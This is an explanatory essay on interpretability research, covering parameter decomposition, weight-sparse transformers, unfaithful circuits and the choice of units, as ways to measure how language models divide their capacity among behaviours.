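All four layers have the same number of weights, but the first and last contain 72% of the parts. This fits Bloom's prediction that a trained model would keep mainly early-layer and late-layer circuits, but the support is weak because the table describes one finished model with only four layers and doesn't show how much any part matters. The first layer may also need many narrow parts simply because it is the first to process the individual tokens.

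Singular value decomposition could produce up to 24 × 768 = 18,432 rank-one pieces that don't overlap. VPD found about half as many, so the count gives no sign that this model packs in more computations than it has dimensions. Bushnaq's early results for GPT-2 small pointed the same way. However, VPD may have merged some circuits. A comment under the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that were all active on every token.

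The number of these parts in use doesn't depend much on how many VPD is allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different way of counting. Transcoders given larger dictionaries of features used nearly all of them, partly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. A budget based on transcoder features would therefore grow with the size of the dictionary.

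Many of the parts have recognisable roles, such as one in layer 1 that responds to the word "it". Most attention parts span several heads. One pair of parts is largely responsible for attention to the previous token. One head shows this behaviour most clearly, but the same pair also produces it in other heads. Counting capacity in whole heads would therefore assign too much to that head and too little to the others.

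### How much is still missing

Together, the parts reproduce the model well, but they do so less well when only the parts each token supposedly needs are used. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the resulting losses with the original model's training curve to see how much of its training the model had needed to reach each loss.

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Share of the original training compute |
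|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With a rise of 0.3 nats, the last version is no better than the original model was after 8% of its training. The decomposition could therefore be missing much of what the model learned later.

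The search for damaging combinations also finds larger errors the longer it runs. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 40 nats after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every possible search, because a search can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are not really in use. But they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, so there is no definite point at which the list of parts is complete.

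The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The size of the remaining error suggests that measuring allocation in a large model will require a better method as well as more compute.

### From parts to a budget

Making a budget would mean listing the parts that each behaviour needs, adding up their sizes and checking which parts appear on more than one list. Bushnaq and colleagues did something close to the first step for a few single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of parts that would keep this prediction likely even when they weakened the other parts in combinations chosen to be damaging, and found a set of 150. The equivalent set for "his" after "The prince lost" had 160. Of the 150 parts in the first set, 95 also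 appeared at the same token positions in the second, an intersection over union of 95/215, or 0.44.

The parts also differ in size. A rank-one part of an attention matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The set for "her" takes at most 576,000 numbers, or 2% of the weights outside the embeddings. The total could be lower because these sets can list the same part at several token positions. A budget for weights should count such a part once, while a budget for room in the stream should count it at every position where it writes.

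The 95 shared parts are harder to assign. Counting them in full for both predictions gives 310 entries for 215 distinct parts. Counting only the parts that a prediction doesn't share gives 55 for "her", but that number would shrink with every similar sentence added to the list. The parts behind attention to the previous token are an extreme case. They are in use on at least 96% of tokens, so almost every behaviour depends on them, and removing a single behaviour would rarely free them. Companies have the same difficulty in dividing overheads among their products. A budget should probably give both the number of parts a behaviour uses and the number that would be freed if it disappeared.

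The choice of test matters even more. Six parts were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895 when Bushnaq and colleagues removed all the others together, without searching for damaging combinations. That is higher than in the intact model, because the six parts leave out computations that favour other words. When the search could bring some of those computations back, the probability fell below 0.0005. Even the set of 150 kept it at only 0.443. The same prediction can therefore require six parts or 150, depending on what has to stay unchanged when the rest of the model varies.

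A surprising number of the decomposition's roughly 10,000 parts seem to help the model close brackets and other delimiters, which is a clue to how the model divides its capacity. The set for a single angle bracket has 158 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this may be one of the few tasks simple enough for such a small model to do well. This allocation would make sense if giving more capacity to harder tasks brought little improvement. To test this explanation, they would also need to compare how much the loss rises when these parts are removed with how much it rises when parts that serve other tasks are removed.

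### Training with scarce connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to predict Python code while keeping most weights at exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived. Each model also had a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store common pairs.

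The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the activity of everything else fixed at its average. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons, single attention-head channels, and points where a component reads or writes one dimension of the stream, and each connection is one nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

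One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. Two early neurons detect the opening mark and record its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. These neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections are used for something else. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large fraction of the weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. But a single weight can still belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

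At a fixed model size, zeroing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues widened the model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions better. This suggests that the circuits had been short of separate neurons and dimensions as well as connections. But a wider model also has more possible places for its connections, and their placement can itself store information.

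The method is hard to scale. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are poorly suited to scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

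Limiting the number of connections also changes what is scarce, so a sparse model may divide its capacity differently from an ordinary one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the absence of interference weights a big advantage of the approach. For a study of allocation it is also a drawback, because interference may help determine how an ordinary model shares its dimensions. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse one alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activity. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model switched to the other mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

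### When a small circuit misleads

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. As before, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But some of the circuits worked differently from the model they came from.

In one test, the search had to find a circuit for the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, so a good score evidently doesn't prove that the model already contained the circuit. The search does favour real tasks, since the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took only about ten nodes. In another case, an attention head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the small circuit.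 The circuit still worked because it had kept only channels that respond strongly to names.

A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only examples in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model must have been using the first name, because it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts. Of the 77 circuits that reached the required loss, many followed the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences.

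Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had fixed them at their average activity. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that using the average might have been more faithful. Layer normalisation also amplifies the signals that remain in a small circuit. Preventing this made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another. Drori concludes that the search for circuits is flawed, but this leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

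One respondent called the examples of nodes changing their roles "very crisp", but had generally found that fixing nodes at their average gave smaller circuits than setting them to zero. Another, a researcher working on parameter decomposition, reported similar problems and recommended searching for the most damaging combinations of removals, as VPD does.

Gao and colleagues had already tested their small circuits. Removing them from the full models badly damaged performance on the tasks. One circuit measured how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the preceding text, so they predicted that it would fail on very long lists. The full model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss on the original examples, because the wrong circuits in Drori's experiment also achieved a low loss.

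### More than one answer

Some behaviours may have no single circuit. Suppose that neuron A can produce an answer alone, and that neurons B and C can produce it together. Then A is one circuit for the behaviour, and B and C form another. Computer scientists call both circuits minimal, because removing any neuron from either one breaks it, but only A is a minimum, the smallest possible circuit. The two circuits share no neurons, so the behaviour uses one neuron, two or three, depending on whether one counts the smaller circuit, the larger one or both. The backup heads in GPT-2 small make this ambiguity a practical problem.

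Finding the smallest circuit can also take too much computation to be feasible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. Some of them only require the circuit to reproduce the network's output on a single input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and many versions are hard even to approximate.

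These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out good methods for the networks that training produces. But they mean that the size of a circuit found by a practical search is normally only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. If the circuit found for one task is twice as large as the circuit found for another, the search may have done worse on the first task.

Adolfi and colleagues also describe easier problems, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which efficient algorithms can do. A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break the behaviour, but it may include neurons that do nothing useful. For a budget, such circuits could give a safe upper limit, though possibly a very loose one. The neurons common to every minimal circuit would give a lower limit, which is zero in the example above.

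### The same behaviour in different units

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the size of a circuit depends on which units are counted. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Researchers often describe an MLP layer by its output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the layer's neurons, just before the last matrix turns them into that vector. Circuits of the same quality then needed about one hundredth as many units.

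An MLP layer performs the same computation whether it is described by its neurons or by the dimensions of its output. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so it can be inactive while its neighbours are active. But a single active neuron writes along a direction that generally involves every dimension of the residual stream, so counting output dimensions can make its effect look like the work of thousands of units.

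Most researchers had turned to learned features because they believed neurons were too entangled to form small circuits. At first, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to a better method of estimating which units matter. With that method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, both when only they were left intact and when only they were removed. The measured size of a circuit therefore depended on both the choice of units and the method used to find them.

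Recovering 80% of the model's performance took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons. A circuit with relatively few neurons can still be far too complicated to read. Similarly, even a tiny transformer has millions of virtual weights.

The choice of units can also change the apparent depth of a circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit that works in several steps. The transcoder sometimes replaced these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. In a real model, this would make capacity appear to move from the middle layers to direct links between early layers and the output, although the weights hadn't changed.

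### What would survive a change of units

A count such as "this skill uses 200 neurons" can't be converted into a number of features or parts. The ratio between two skills' counts may also change with the unit, since a new unit may divide one skill's mechanism more finely than the other's. A claim that one skill uses more capacity than another would be more convincing if it held for neurons, learned features and VPD parts, and across repeated searches. None of these studies makes that comparison.

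Results that do not require a list of circuits are unaffected. These include how much the loss rises when a given layer is removed, the local learning coefficient of a whole model, how many random facts a model can store, and how common a fact has to be before a model of a given size learns it.

The limit on total feature capacity holds for any choice of feature vectors, but each feature's share depends on that choice. If a finer dictionary lists a feature that has a whole dimension to itself as two identical features, the formula gives each of them 1/2, so together they still take up one dimension. Measuring how much of the space a group of related features occupies should therefore be more reliable than counting them, provided that the two dictionaries being compared cover the same space.

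Sharing between circuits is harder to establish, because circuits that overlap in whole heads may not overlap in finer units. A stronger test would be to disable one task with several edits, each made in a different kind of unit, and check whether every edit also damages the other task. If only the edits to whole heads did, the overlap would probably be a result of the choice of unit.

The same steps of a computation can sometimes be recognised in different kinds of units. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier researchers had traced these steps in another model with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the transcoder features, such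 as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the answer as expected, but changing the sixth, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. The agreement is good evidence for the intermediate step through Texas, but it doesn't show how much capacity that step takes, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and set aside the other 234.
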